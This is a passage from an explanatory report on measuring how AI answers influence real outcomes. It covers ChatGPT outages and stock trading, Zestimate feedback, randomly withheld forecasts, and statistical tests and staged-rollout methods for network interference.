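Zillow's accuracy may come partly from influencing prices as well as learning from them. In March 2022, the company reported a median error of 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for others. Once a home is on the market, Zillow can use the asking price, which the earlier Zestimate may have influenced.

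A loop like this could in theory sustain an error indefinitely. To test this, Fu and colleagues simulated a market of 10,000 similar homes and raised their Zestimates by an average of 20%. Asking prices and sale prices jumped, but both returned to normal after about 60 weeks. Each step in the loop passed on only part of the error, and averaging across homes reduced it further.

They found a similar pattern in real sales after the United States declared a COVID-19 emergency in March 2020. In the following weeks, sale prices were unusually high in some postcodes and unusually low in others, even after the researchers adjusted for the types of homes and neighbourhoods. The gap between them closed within a few months. It should have persisted or widened if the loop had been sustaining errors.

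This is reassuring about one-off errors, but less so about permanent ones. If Zillow's algorithm always overvalued homes with swimming pools, it would add the same error at every update. The simulation also assumes that each home has a fixed underlying price that the market returns to.

The missing intercept is a problem here too. Fu and colleagues adjusted for each city and two-week period so that general market changes would not distort their results. But if Zestimates had raised the price of every home in Boston by the same percentage, this adjustment would have removed that effect as well. Their figures measure what happens when one home's estimate rises relative to others. When they simulated a rise in every estimate at once, they had to assume the same figures would apply.

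### Trading when ChatGPT is down

Nearly half of the 2,175 individual investors surveyed by Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024) already used generative AI. Researchers can't see which trades followed a consultation, but they can observe what happens to the whole market when ChatGPT stops working. An outage affects everyone at the same time, so it can reveal changes that a comparison between traders would miss.

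Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading*, found that trading in American shares fell during ChatGPT outages. They studied eight outages between February and August 2023, which Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, says lasted about two hours on average. Trading volume was about 10% below its usual level. The decline appeared only after about 30 minutes, which suggests that people were using ChatGPT to analyse information rather than to place orders. It was larger for companies with news that day.

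A more recent study, *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026), compared trading in 2,340 stocks during each of 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same time of day over the previous five trading days. Individual investors' trading volume fell by 5.6%. Stock-price volatility from the whole market moving together fell by 27.5%, while company-specific volatility fell by 12.1%.

These results suggest that ChatGPT leads investors to make similar trades at the same time. In the study, the strongest common pattern in stock returns explained 17.0% of their variation at normal times and 11.4% during ChatGPT outages. Many of investors' mistakes cancel out when they differ, but similar answers can lead investors to make the same mistakes, which can add up and move the price for everyone, including people who never use AI.

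Researchers disagree about whether this makes prices better or worse. Cheng and colleagues found that trading with ChatGPT's help made prices more informative in the long run. Xiaoxue He found that prices tended to reverse after individual investors sold heavily, which suggests overreaction, although much of this evidence is statistically weak. The two studies may be measuring different investors. The fall in trading that Cheng and colleagues found was larger for companies with more short-term institutional owners, while Xiaoxue He studied individual investors.

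Both could also be right at different levels of use. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model in which AI at first brings more information into prices but also makes traders' errors more alike. As more people adopt it, the shared errors eventually outweigh the extra information. The paper also finds evidence that prices incorporate information more slowly during AI outages, which supports the idea that AI was helping at the time.

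We can't tell from these studies how far AI has moved the price of any particular share. An outage stops new answers, but it doesn't reverse trades people have already made. Some investors may also switch to another AI, which would make the measured effect too small. Xiaoxue He had no data on what people asked or which accounts used ChatGPT.

Agreement between AI answers and share prices is even weaker evidence of influence. A researcher quoted by CUHK Business School argues that AI mostly repeats the mood already in the market, although he adds that people who act on its answers could push a price up. ChatGPT outages help separate these explanations. Individual investors' trades began to match AI assessments of the news soon after ChatGPT's release, and WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that the match dropped off when ChatGPT was down.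 If the trades and the assessments had only reflected the same mood, an outage should have made little difference.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a certain event happens. If a contract pays $1, people often read a price of $0.62 as a 62% chance of the event. When someone trades on an AI forecast, the trade can move the price, so the AI's forecast can look like the judgement of a crowd.

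Some prediction markets set prices with a formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule. In a simple two-outcome version, the price of a "yes" contract is 1/(1 + e^(−q/b)), where q is the number of "yes" contracts sold minus the number of "no" contracts, and b controls how many trades it takes to move the price. If b is 100 and the price starts at $0.50, a trader who believes an AI's forecast of 62% can move the price to $0.62 by buying 49 contracts for about $27. Other visitors then see 62%, with no sign that it came from an AI.

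If those visitors have better information, they can profit by trading the other way, which pushes the price back. If they take the new price as evidence, the price may stay at 62%. A later AI that reads the price could then treat it as independent support for the original forecast, as with the repeated truancy claim.

Recent studies of AI in prediction markets mostly avoid this problem instead of measuring it. *Foresight Arena* (2026) scores AI forecasts on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, but the AI systems don't trade there, so the test doesn't move prices through trades. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) lets AI systems trade against a replay of past market data, so other traders' decisions can't change in response, however large the AI's trades are.

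*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) studies AI systems trading with each other in experimental markets. The researchers record every prompt, decision and trade, and their software calculates how much a proposed trade would move the price. This log is probably far more complete than any real market's, but it can't show how human traders would respond to a price that an AI had moved, because these markets have no human traders.

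## Can unrecorded influence be detected, and how much of it can be proved?

ChatGPT outages can help detect unrecorded influence because they stop new answers for everyone, whether or not anyone logged a consultation. A developer can create a similar comparison by randomly choosing which answers to release, which reveals some of the influence that tags miss. With more statistical work, this comparison can also prove that answers about other events changed at least a certain number of outcomes.

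### Withholding some answers at random

Suppose a district's AI makes a forecast for every student, but the district tosses a coin to decide whether to release each forecast to the school. An analyst then compares graduation rates by whether the forecast was released instead of whether anyone consulted it. This comparison counts the forecast's influence whether a teacher opened it or heard about it from a colleague, because neither could happen if the district withheld it.

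In the earlier example of wrong tags, forecasts reached the teachers of 55% of students and raised those students' graduation rate from 0.60 to 0.70, but the tag contrast was only 0.075. If the district released forecasts at random, students whose forecasts were released would graduate at a rate of 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.655, and the others at the correct baseline of 0.60. The difference of 0.055 is the effect of releasing a forecast, averaged over students whose teachers learn of it and students whose teachers don't. To recover the effect of 0.10 on students whose teachers learn of it, the analyst would also need to know that forecasts reached the teachers of 55% of students.

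Thompson, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *User-generated content shapes judicial reasoning*, used this design to test whether Wikipedia articles about Irish Supreme Court decisions affect Irish judges' later judgments. Law students wrote roughly 150 articles, according to LawNext's *Scientists conclude that Wikipedia influences judges legal reasoning* (2022), and the researchers published a random selection of them. They then compared how often judges cited the cases and checked whether the wording of judgments resembled the articles. In MIT CSAIL's *How Wikipedia influences judicial behavior*, Thompson says the results show that Wikipedia influences both what judges cite and how they write.

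The researchers compared cases with a published article to cases without one, so they did not need a record of who had read what. The difference between the two groups would include any influence on a judge who read an article, or who heard its argument from a clerk or barrister who had read it.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) describes a medical version of random release, in which doctors receive computer-generated risk scores for most patients but not for a randomly chosen hold-out set. Patients in the hold-out set can have the same treatments as everyone else. Comparing the two groups measures the effect of the scores, and developers retrain the model only on the hold-out set. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) argues mathematically that, under its assumptions, the total cost of using a hold-out set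 can grow more slowly than the population, while the total cost of the alternatives grows at least in proportion to it.

### What random release leaves out

Random release captures an answer's influence on its own event, but not its influence on other events. If judges can include only a limited number of citations, a case with a Wikipedia article might take citations from a case without one. Suppose the two groups are equal in size, and each case with an article gains one citation that a case without one loses. The comparison would show a difference of two citations per case, although the total had not changed.

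Hold-out sets have the same weakness. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets* argues that the scores' influence is absent from the hold-out data. That is true of a patient's own score, but a doctor who has come to rely on scores may be less careful when examining a patient who has none, as may have happened in the Polish colonoscopy clinics. In the earlier population of 1,000 records, the rate of good outcomes in a random hold-out set would still have been 0.08 above the no-answer baseline.

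Random release is also harder for a general chatbot than for a school or a hospital. A risk score concerns one patient, so the hospital knows whose case to withhold it from. An answer about truancy in general may affect thousands of students, and the chatbot company can't withhold it from half of them. Users who get no answer may also switch to another AI, as they can during an outage.

### Testing whether anyone influenced anyone else

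Once a developer has randomised releases, an analyst can test the no-interference assumption, but the usual randomisation test, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, can't do this directly. That test reassigns the treatments on paper many times and checks how often chance alone would give a result as extreme as the real one. This requires a hypothesis that specifies every outcome under every reassignment. Under the no-interference hypothesis, a student's own forecast may still affect her outcome, so the analyst can't work out what would have happened to Ana if the school had never received her forecast.

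Athey, Eckles and Imbens (2015), in *Exact P-values for Network Interference*, solve this by measuring outcomes only for a chosen subset of people, called focal units. The analyst keeps the focal units' treatments fixed and reassigns only other people's treatments. If there is no interference, the focal units' outcomes would be the same under every such reassignment, so no outcomes are missing.

For example, suppose 16 students form eight pairs of study partners, and the school receives forecasts for a random eight of the students. The analyst picks one focal student from each pair without looking at the forecasts or results. The school turns out to have received forecasts for four of the eight partners. The four focal students with those partners all graduate, and the other four do not. There are 70 ways to choose four partners from eight, and only two of them, the actual choice and its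 reverse, would produce a gap in graduation rates this large. If there is no interference, the probability of a gap at least this large (the p-value) is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03.

The result is exact for a network of any size or shape. A poor choice of focal students makes the test less likely to find real influence, but it doesn't cause false alarms. Athey and colleagues extend the method to test for influence at a distance, such as whether treating the friends of a person's friends affects that person. A developer could use this extension to check whether a record of direct contacts leaves out important connections.

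However, rejecting the hypothesis proves very little. Bhadra and Schweinberger state the alternative as follows: for some unit, under some pair of treatment patterns, the outcome depends on how others were treated. A p-value of 0.0001 could result from widespread influence, or from answers about other events affecting only a small share of a very large dataset. *Randomization tests for model specification in causal inference under network interference* (2026) adds that such tests do not address how the influence spreads.

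These tests also need random assignment, so an analyst can't run them on ordinary consultation tags. If good teachers tend to work together and also tend to read forecasts, students with many tagged classmates will do well even if the forecasts have no influence.

### The LinkedIn experiment

Pouget-Abadie, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2017), in *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms*, test for interference by randomising individuals in one part of the population while randomising whole clusters of connected people in the other. Without interference, both experiments should give the same estimate on average. If people influence their contacts, the estimates will usually differ, because someone in a treated cluster has more treated contacts.

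Suppose a person's outcome rises by 0.05 if they are treated, plus 0.20 times the share of their contacts who are treated. Randomising individuals gives an estimate of about 0.05. If 28% of each person's contacts are in the same cluster as that person, randomising clusters gives about 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.28 = 0.106. The difference between the estimates shows that contacts influence the outcome, but even the larger estimate is well below the total effect of treating everyone, which is 0.25.

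The researchers applied this to a new method of ranking posts in LinkedIn's feed, launched in August 2016. A user who sees better posts may share more of them, which changes what that user's contacts see. The researchers divided the network into 3,000 clusters, with about 28% of connections falling within a cluster, and included several million users in each part of the experiment. The two parts showed no significant difference before the launch (p = 0.68) but a significant one two months after it (p = 0.048), when the estimate from randomising clusters was larger.

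This is fairly weak evidence on its own. The p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the team tested several LinkedIn experiments, which makes one such result more likely by chance. Pouget-Abadie and colleagues had expected strong interference. If millions of users were barely enough to detect it, a similar test could easily miss a weaker effect.

AI companies may find it easier to test for interference during a gradual launch. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) describes a test for products released to users in stages. The test works alongside a company's existing experiments and doesn't require knowing beforehand how people influence each other.

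Its suggested next step is to use ordinary methods if the test finds no interference and redesign the experiment if it does. Yanagi (2026), in *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference*, warns that letting the test choose the later analysis can invalidate that analysis, because data that pass the test are not a typical sample of what the experiment could have produced. The remedy is to calculate the later p-value using only treatment assignments that would have led to the same result in the first test. This corrects the error rate, but a developer who finds no interference must still assume there is none, and the first test may have been too weak to detect it.

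### From a test to a count

Choi (2024), in *Estimating the prevalence of indirect effects and other spillovers*, derives a minimum number of affected units from a test of no interference. The method needs randomised treatments and yes-or-no outcomes, but no assumptions about who influences whom, how strongly, or in which direction.

For each event i, let θ_i be the outcome that would have occurred if the AI had treated event i exactly as it did but had released no answers about any other event. Choi calls this isolated treatment. If Y_i is the recorded outcome, then |Y_i − θ_i| is 1 when answers about other events changed the outcome and 0 when they did not. Nobody can observe this difference, but its sum over all events is the number of affected events.

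The analyst then needs an exposure indicator, W_i, which is 1 if event i had many neighbours with released answers and 0 if it had few. The analyst can identify neighbours from a rough guide such as home addresses. If the guide is poor, W will be only weakly related to real exposure, and the method will detect less influence but will not overstate it.

The isolated outcome θ_i depends only on event i's own treatment, while W_i depends on coin tosses for other events. In a large experiment, good isolated outcomes should therefore be about equally common among exposed and unexposed events, once the analyst allows for each event's chance of exposure. To do this, the analyst weights each exposed event by u_i = 1 divided by its chance of exposure, and each unexposed event by u_i = −1 divided by its chance of non-exposure. The weighted sum of the isolated outcomes is then zero on average.

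If the recorded outcomes are much less balanced than that, answers about other events must have changed some of them. To find a lower bound on how many, the analyst considers every possible list of isolated outcomes and rejects those too unbalanced to be plausible. The bound is the smallest number of places in which any remaining list differs from the recorded outcomes. Statisticians call this inverting a test. With thousands of events there are too many lists to check one by one, so Choi uses an optimisation program that can make the bound smaller than necessary but not larger.

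There is also a simple point estimate:

|u′(Y − 0.5)| / max|u|

Here u′(Y − 0.5) means the sum of u_i × (Y_i − 0.5) over all events. It measures the imbalance in the recorded outcomes, and changing one outcome can change it by at most max|u|. The 0.5 replaces the unknown isolated outcomes, which is reasonable in a large experiment because their weighted sum should be close to zero.

### An example with 10,000 events

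Suppose a district lists 10,000 students by address and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether to release the AI's forecast. It treats the next student on the list as each student's neighbour, and the first as the last one's. W is 1 if the district released the neighbour's forecast. W is 1 for exactly half the students, and 56% of them graduate, compared with 50% of the others.

| | Students | Graduates |
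|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's forecast released (W = 1) | 5,000 | 2,800 |
| Neighbour's forecast withheld (W = 0) | 5,000 | 2,500 |

Each student had a 50% chance of exposure, so the weights are 2 for exposed students and −2 for the others. The sum of Y − 0.5 is 300 for the exposed students and zero for the others, so the weighted sum is 600. Dividing by 2 gives an estimate of at least 300 affected students.

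The 95% bound is the smallest number of recorded outcomes, k, that answers about other students could plausibly have changed. The gap shrinks most if all k belong to unexposed students who would have graduated in isolation. The isolated outcomes would then include 5,300 + k graduates, with 300 − k more in the exposed group than in the other. Chance can plausibly explain a gap of up to 1.96 × √(5,300 + k). If k is 155, the gap is 145, just over the limit of 144.8, but if k is 156, the gap is 144, which is within the limit. The district can therefore say with 95% confidence that answers about other students changed at least 156 outcomes, or about 1.6% of the total.

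The real number could be far higher. If neighbours' forecasts helped 800 of the exposed students to graduate and caused another 500 to fail, they would have changed 1,300 outcomes, and the table would look the same. The estimate is close only if exposure nearly always pushes outcomes in the same direction and every event has about an even chance of exposure. The district also can't tell from the bound whether the influence was good or bad overall.

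The district could prove much less with a smaller gap. If the graduation rates were 51% and 50%, the estimate would be 50 students, but the 95% bound would be zero. With 10,000 students, a gap below about 2.8 percentage points isn't enough to prove that even one outcome changed. Real influence could easily produce a gap that small, because a list of addresses may be a poor guide to who talks to whom.

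### The deworming study

Choi applied the method to an experiment in Kenya in which Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer studied free treatment for intestinal worms. Some schools received the treatment in 1998 and others later. Treated children can catch worms again from untreated ones, so a school's infection rate may depend on which nearby schools received the treatment.

The analysis covered 1,969 students. It counted a school as exposed if at least half of the other participating schools within six kilometres had received the treatment:

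| Nearby schools | Own school | Students reporting an infection in 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| At least half treated | Treated | 14% |
| At least half treated | Untreated | 22% |
| Fewer than half treated | Treated | 23% |
| Fewer than half treated | Untreated | 53% |

Treatment at other schools affected an estimated minimum of 190 students, or 9.6%. The 95% lower bound on that estimate was only 0.3%, or about six students, despite the large differences in the table. One reason is that the experiment assigned treatment to whole schools, so it had about 50 independent units instead of 1,969. Choi also had to assume that the assignment was as good as random, because the organisers had listed the schools by area and name and put every third school in the same group.

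Miguel and Kremer estimated the spillovers more precisely, but they assumed that a school could be affected only by others within a certain distance. Choi's bound is valid even if infections spread further. Nobody reliably knows who influences whom when people use AI answers, so a less precise result that doesn't depend on such assumptions may be more useful.

### A larger number for a different quantity

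*Agnostic Characterization of Interference in Randomized Experiments* (Choi, 2024) later calls these bounds valid but "very loose" and proposes a tighter method. For the 10,000 students, the new estimate is the six-percentage-point gap multiplied by the number of students, or 600.

But 600 and 300 are estimates of different things. The new method counts every student whose outcome could depend on forecasts about others, whether or not it did this time. Suppose 600 students would graduate if the district released their neighbour's forecast and fail if it didn't. With even odds, the district will release it for about 300 of them, and only those 300 outcomes will differ from what would have happened without forecasts about others. A developer who wants to know how many existing records the AI has influenced needs the smaller figure.

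The new estimate is also only a lower bound. Choi gives an example with 100 people, in which 80% of the treated group and 40% of the untreated group have a good outcome. The treatment could have helped 40 people and made no difference to the rest, but the same percentages would appear if it helped 60 people and harmed 20, affecting 80 in total. Choi also constructs a case in which all 100 are affected, so the data alone cannot provide a useful upper bound.

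### If answers never make an outcome worse

The bounds so far count changed outcomes but don't show whether they improved. Choi (2018), in *Estimation of Monotone Treatment Effects in Network Experiments*, addresses a question closer to what a developer wants to know, which is how many more good outcomes occurred than would have if nobody had received the treatment. Choi calls this difference the attributable effect. For an AI, it is the number of good outcomes on record minus the number in the no-answer baseline.

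This more useful quantity requires the extra assumption that the treatment never makes anyone's outcome worse, either directly or through other people. Under this assumption, events without an answer turn out at least as well as they would have if the AI had released no answers at all. Because the developer chose these events at random, their rate of good outcomes is, apart from sampling error, an upper bound on the baseline for everyone.

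In the population of 1,000 records, the rate of good outcomes was 0.40 overall and 0.38 for records without an answer. If the developer had assigned the answers at random, the baseline could be at most about 0.38, so the answers must have produced at least 20 good outcomes. The true number was 100, so the method misses all 80 that came from spillovers.

The assumption can also fail. Under the earlier rule, where each answer helped its own unit and hurt all the others, the AI reduced the population's good outcomes by 60, but the method would still show a gain of at least 20. A school with a fixed number of tutoring places should therefore not use the method.

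The assumption is easier to accept in some other cases. On the day of the 2010 US midterm elections, Facebook showed users a banner encouraging them to vote. A randomly chosen group also saw pictures of friends who had clicked a button marked "I voted". Choi finds with 95% confidence that the pictures caused at least 1,199,323 people to click the button, or 2.0% of those who saw the pictures. This matches the original researchers' estimate, which assumed no interference. Choi's result holds even if seeing a particular friend put some people off, as long as the pictures did not reduce the total number of clicks among people who never saw them.

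The deworming study recorded 647 infections. If treatment never increased the risk of infection, at least 829 would have occurred without it (95% confidence), so it prevented at least 182. The method did not use the schools' locations.

Choi also offers a version that uses a network to find spillovers. In simulations, it worked best when each treatment produced a separate cluster of changed outcomes. Adding more treatments to the same area could make the estimates less accurate because the clusters merged. When each treatment's effects were spread thinly over a wide area, the bound was far below the true number. These results are discouraging for measuring the influence of a popular AI, whose answers reach many people in the same place and whose influence may be spread thinly and widely.

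### Influence on exposed and unexposed events alike

Influence that reaches everyone equally cancels out of both Choi's bounds and the tag contrast. Suppose a newspaper publishes the district's forecasts, every school hires attendance officers in response, and graduation rates rise by ten percentage points for all 10,000 students. The forecasts have produced another 1,000 graduates, but the gap is still six points and the point estimate 300.

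The 95% bound falls from 156 students to 143. With more graduates in total, chance alone can produce a slightly larger gap between the groups. The district can therefore prove less influence than before, although the true amount has risen sharply.

The bound on the attributable effect has the same problem. The newspaper story raises graduation rates among students whose forecasts the district withheld, so the upper bound on the baseline also rises by ten points. The extra 1,000 graduates then look like students who would have graduated anyway. Both calculations would also miss a price change that affects every buyer.

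Every student is exposed to the newspaper story, so choosing better neighbours for W would not help detect its influence. The analyst would need outcomes from a place or time that the story did not reach.

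## Can total influence be estimated without knowing who influenced whom?

If a developer releases an AI's answers gradually, an analyst can compare everyone's average outcome at different stages, including early ones when few people had the answers. This can reveal influence that cancels out of comparisons within a single stage. The analyst doesn't need to know who influenced whom, but does need assumptions about how influences combine and how quickly they spread.

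### How much interference standard methods can tolerate

Sävje and colleagues showed that standard experiments can tolerate limited interference. They measure it by the average interference dependence, d_avg, which is the average number of links per unit. Two units are linked if some unit's treatment can affect both of their outcomes, and every unit counts as linked to itself. So d_avg equals 1 when there is no interference and n, the number of units, when every pair is linked.

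If a coin toss decides each unit's treatment, the error of the usual estimators is on the order of √(d_avg/n). Suppose 10,000 students belong to study groups of five, and a consultation about one student can affect anyone in the same group but nobody else. Then d_avg is 5, and √(5/10,000) is about 0.022, compared with 0.01 without interference. The experiment is roughly as precise as one with 2,000 students who don't influence each other. An analyst who didn't know about the groups might miss this loss of precision, because the usual confidence interval formulas generally don't account for it.

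More data reduces the error only if d_avg grows more slowly than n. If each group contained 1% of the students, however many there were, the error would stay at about 0.1. Sävje and colleagues prove that when d_avg grows in proportion to n, no experimental design makes the usual estimators converge on the right answer for all possible outcomes.

A single influential consultation can raise d_avg to its maximum. In the truancy case, one analyst's query led to a headline that any school could act on. If that query could affect every school's records, every pair of records is linked and d_avg equals n, even if no other consultation had wider influence.

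But a high d_avg doesn't always mean a large error, because d_avg counts links without measuring their strength. In the earlier population of 1,000 records, d_avg is 1,000 because each consultation slightly changed every outcome, yet the tag contrast was very close to the direct effect. An analyst who doesn't know how strong the links are can't assume the error will be that small.

Even when the usual estimators converge, they estimate the effect of one more consultation, not the total effect. In that population, the effect of one more consultation is about 0.05 and the total effect is about 0.25.

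### Why the total effect needs stronger assumptions

*Limitations of design-based causal inference and A/B testing* (Basse and Airoldi, 2017) proves that no method can reliably estimate the total effect if interference can take any form. An experiment shows the outcomes under only one pattern of treatments. Without further assumptions, those outcomes provide no information about what would happen under any other pattern.

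Suppose a school tosses a coin for each student in a class of 30 to decide whether a teacher consults the AI. Only two of the roughly one billion possible patterns give direct evidence of the total effect: a consultation for all 30 students, or for none. An estimator that is right on average exists but is useless in practice. It gives zero unless one of those two patterns occurs, and then it multiplies the class's average outcome by about a billion, with a minus sign if there were no consultations. If the school instead fixes the number of consultations at 15, neither pattern can occur and no estimator is right on average.

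Even a biased estimator can't guarantee a small error. If outcomes lie between 0 and M, then for every estimator and sample size, some possible outcomes give a mean squared error of at least M²/8. For a graduation rate, M is 1, so the typical error for those outcomes is at least √(1/8), or about 35 percentage points. By contrast, if 10,000 students don't influence each other, comparing two equal groups gives a typical error of at most two percentage points.

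The proof uses outcomes that stay the same whenever some people have the treatment and others don't, and differ only when everyone or no one has it. Real outcomes are unlikely to be so extreme, but a milder version is plausible. For example, if an AI's advice causes a shortage only when nearly everyone follows it, a trial in which half the population follows it will not reveal the shortage.

A complete map of who influences whom may not help much either. Basse and Airoldi examine an unbiased estimator that uses only people whose contacts all received the same treatment as they did. If coin tosses decide the treatments in a random network of 10,000 people with about 100 contacts each, any one person has less than a one in 10³⁰ chance of meeting this condition. If the share of pairs who are connected stays the same as the population grows, the estimator becomes less precise.

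### Releasing answers in stages

*Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) assumes a limit, β, on how many treatments can interact. If β is 1, each treatment adds a fixed amount to a unit's outcome, regardless of which other units are treated. If β is 2, pairs of treatments can also have joint effects. For example, two schools might gain more when both have an AI, because their teachers can share what they learn. The effects can differ between units, and the analyst doesn't need to know the individual effects.

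The developer gives the AI to a random share x of the schools and raises that share in stages. The chance that two particular schools both have the AI is x², and for three schools it is x³. The expected average outcome is therefore a polynomial in x of degree at most β. An analyst who measures the average at β + 1 different shares, including zero, can work out the polynomial and calculate the average at full release.

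Suppose a state gives an AI forecasting service to none of its schools in the first year, a random 10% in the second and 20% in the third. The average pass rate in a maths exam is 0.300, then 0.3115, then 0.326. If β is 2, the pass rate follows the formula a + bx + cx², where x is the share of schools with the service. The first pass rate gives a = 0.300, and the other two give b = 0.10 and c = 0.15. At full release the pass rate would be 0.300 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.55, so the total effect is 0.55 − 0.300 = 0.25.

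The state has estimated the effect of full release without going above 20%. But the calculation greatly magnifies small errors, as we can see by writing it as a weighted sum:

| Share of schools with the AI | Average pass rate | Weight | Weight × pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 35 | 10.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.3115 | −80 | −24.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.3260 | 45 | 14.67 |
| Total effect | | | 0.25 |

If each average has an independent standard error of about 0.001, the standard error of the total effect is 0.001 × √(35² + 80² + 45²), or about 0.1. Even if students' results were independent, the state would need about 210,000 students a year to measure the averages that precisely. Even with that many students, the 95% confidence interval for the total effect would run from about 0.06 to 0.44.

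Measuring at shares of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 would reduce the error to about 0.01, but half the schools would then have the AI before the state knew its effect. The error grows if the model allows more treatments to interact. If β is 3 and the state takes four evenly spaced measurements up to a share of 0.2, the same measurement errors of 0.001 produce an error of about 1.8 in the estimate. The estimate would be worthless, because no effect on a pass rate can be larger than 1.

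Choosing a lower β makes the estimate more stable but can bias it. If the state assumed β was 1 and drew a straight line through the first and third figures, it would estimate a total effect of 0.13, about half the true value. Cortez and colleagues recommend erring on the low side when β is unknown, so a developer who follows their advice may accept some of this bias.

The method generally fails when there is a threshold, like the five farmers needed to repair the flood bank, or saturation, as when all the tutoring places are full. If pass rates didn't change until half the schools had the AI, all three measurements would be 0.300 and the estimated total effect would be zero. The guaranteed precision also declines as each unit influences more of the others, so the guarantee is weak for a headline or a price that reaches everyone.

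### Using a baseline from before the release

When β is 1, two measurements are enough to estimate total influence. *Estimating Total Treatment Effect in Randomized Experiments with Unknown Network Structure* (Yu, Airoldi and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the average outcome before the experiment from the average during it, then divides the difference by the share of units treated.

In the population of 1,000 records, the no-answer baseline was 0.30, and the average was 0.40 when 40% of the records had a consultation. The formula gives (0.40 − 0.30)/0.4 = 0.25, which equals the total effect. The calculation requires knowing how many records are tagged, but not which ones.

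The earlier measurement makes it possible to estimate total influence without knowing who influenced whom. Yu and colleagues show that without it, simple estimators that weight each person's outcome according to that person's own treatment are generally biased. The exception is a design that always gives the same treatment to people who influence each other, but this usually requires knowing who they are.

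The baseline must be measured before anyone has the treatment, and the outcomes expected without treatment must not change afterwards. Yu and colleagues give the example of a COVID-19 vaccine trial during which a new variant of the virus becomes dominant. If the rate of good outcomes in the 1,000 records would have risen by 0.02 without any consultations, the estimated total effect would be 0.30 instead of 0.25. With consultations on only 10% of the records, the same rise would add 0.20 to the estimate.

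The three-stage calculation is also sensitive to changes over time. If the maths exam were slightly easier in the second year, raising the pass rate by 0.002, the estimated total effect would fall by 0.16.

Cortez and colleagues suggest correcting for changes over time by using people whose outcomes remain at the baseline throughout the experiment. This works only if the AI's influence doesn't reach them. In the 1,000 records, the consultations also raised the rate in untagged records from 0.30 to 0.38. An analyst who mistook that rise for an outside trend and subtracted it would be left with 0.02. Dividing by 0.4 would give 0.05, the same as the tag contrast, because the subtraction would have removed the spillovers.

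### Concentrating the release

A developer can also reduce the error by releasing the AI to a large share of a smaller group. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2025) describes choosing a subset of the population and then releasing the treatment in stages within it. A state willing to give an AI to 10% of its schools could choose 20% of all its schools and release the AI to half of those. The state would then extrapolate from a share of 50% instead of 10%, and scale up the result to the whole state.

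The experiment misses some joint effects between schools inside the chosen group and schools outside it. If none of the effects is negative, the estimate will be too low on average. Choosing whole clusters of connected schools reduces this bias.

Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues tested the method in simulations on a network of Amazon products that customers buy together. When β was 3 and the total release was 10%, an ordinary staged rollout had a mean squared error of 38. Choosing products at random for the first stage reduced the error to 0.32 at best. Using 250 clusters of products with similar features reduced it to 0.22, and clusters based on a complete map of the network reduced it to 0.024. When β was 1 or 2, the two-stage method had little or no advantage over the ordinary rollout.

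The most accurate version therefore depends on knowing who is connected to whom. Connected people are often alike, so clusters can differ from one another. Dividing a state into close-knit towns would keep most influence within each town, but the towns might respond very differently to an AI, and the result would then depend on which towns the state happened to choose. If newspapers or prices carry the AI's influence between towns, even careful clustering would miss some of the joint effects.

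### When influence spreads slowly

The calculations so far assume that the influence of each stage has finished spreading before anyone measures it. Cortez and colleagues give the example of LinkedIn raising the share of users in an experiment from 1% to 20% over five days. Five days might be long enough to see how people respond to a new feature, but in the truancy case the AI's claim still had to pass through a newspaper and a charity after the analyst published it.

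Suppose teachers in the state keep using methods that worked the year before. Each year's pass rate is 0.15 plus half the previous year's rate plus 0.125 times the share of schools with the AI. The rate settles at 0.30 if no school has the AI and at 0.55 if they all do, so the long-run total effect is 0.25. If the state releases the AI to 10% of schools one year and 20% the next, the pass rate rises from 0.30 to 0.3125 and then to 0.33125. The three-stage calculation with β at 2 now gives a total effect of 0.41. Some of the third year's rise is delayed influence from the second year, but the calculation attributes it to schools gaining more when other schools also have the AI.

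A straight line through the first and third figures gives 0.16, which is too low. Slow diffusion can therefore bias the estimate in either direction, depending on the analyst's assumptions.

*Causal Message Passing for Experiments with Unknown and General Network Interference* (Shirani and Bayati, 2023) uses changes in outcomes over time instead of waiting for outcomes to settle. In its model, each person's next outcome depends on a weighted combination of everyone's current outcomes and treatments. The analyst doesn't know the weights, which vary between pairs of people. In a very large population, however, these differences average out, and a fairly simple rule links the average outcome in one period to the average in the next.

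In the state's case, suppose 40% of schools receive the AI at once and keep it. The pass rate rises from 0.30 to 0.35 in the first year, then to 0.375 and 0.3875 in the next two. Each rise is half the previous one, so the rate approaches 0.40. Dividing the eventual rise of 0.10 by the 0.4 of schools that have the AI gives the correct total effect of 0.25. An analyst who used only the first year's rise would estimate 0.125.

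Shirani and Bayati's practical algorithm uses data from two phases of an experiment in which different shares of people receive the treatment. For each phase, it fits a straight line that predicts the average outcome from the previous period's average. The analyst can compare the two lines to estimate how the treatment changes outcomes, then calculate how outcomes would have developed over time if everyone or no one had been treated.

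The method requires outcomes to follow a particular formula and the average strength of people's influence on each other to stay constant. The second assumption may fail for AI answers if people come to rely on them more over time. The method remained fairly accurate in simulations with seasonal trends, but those may be easier to handle than a one-way change. For example, if schools gradually adopted a new curriculum during the rollout, pass rates could change in much the same way as they would if AI influence were slowly spreading. The method also needs some early sign of an effect, so it would miss the influence of an answer that had no effect until a newspaper reported it a year later.

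### Answers already in circulation

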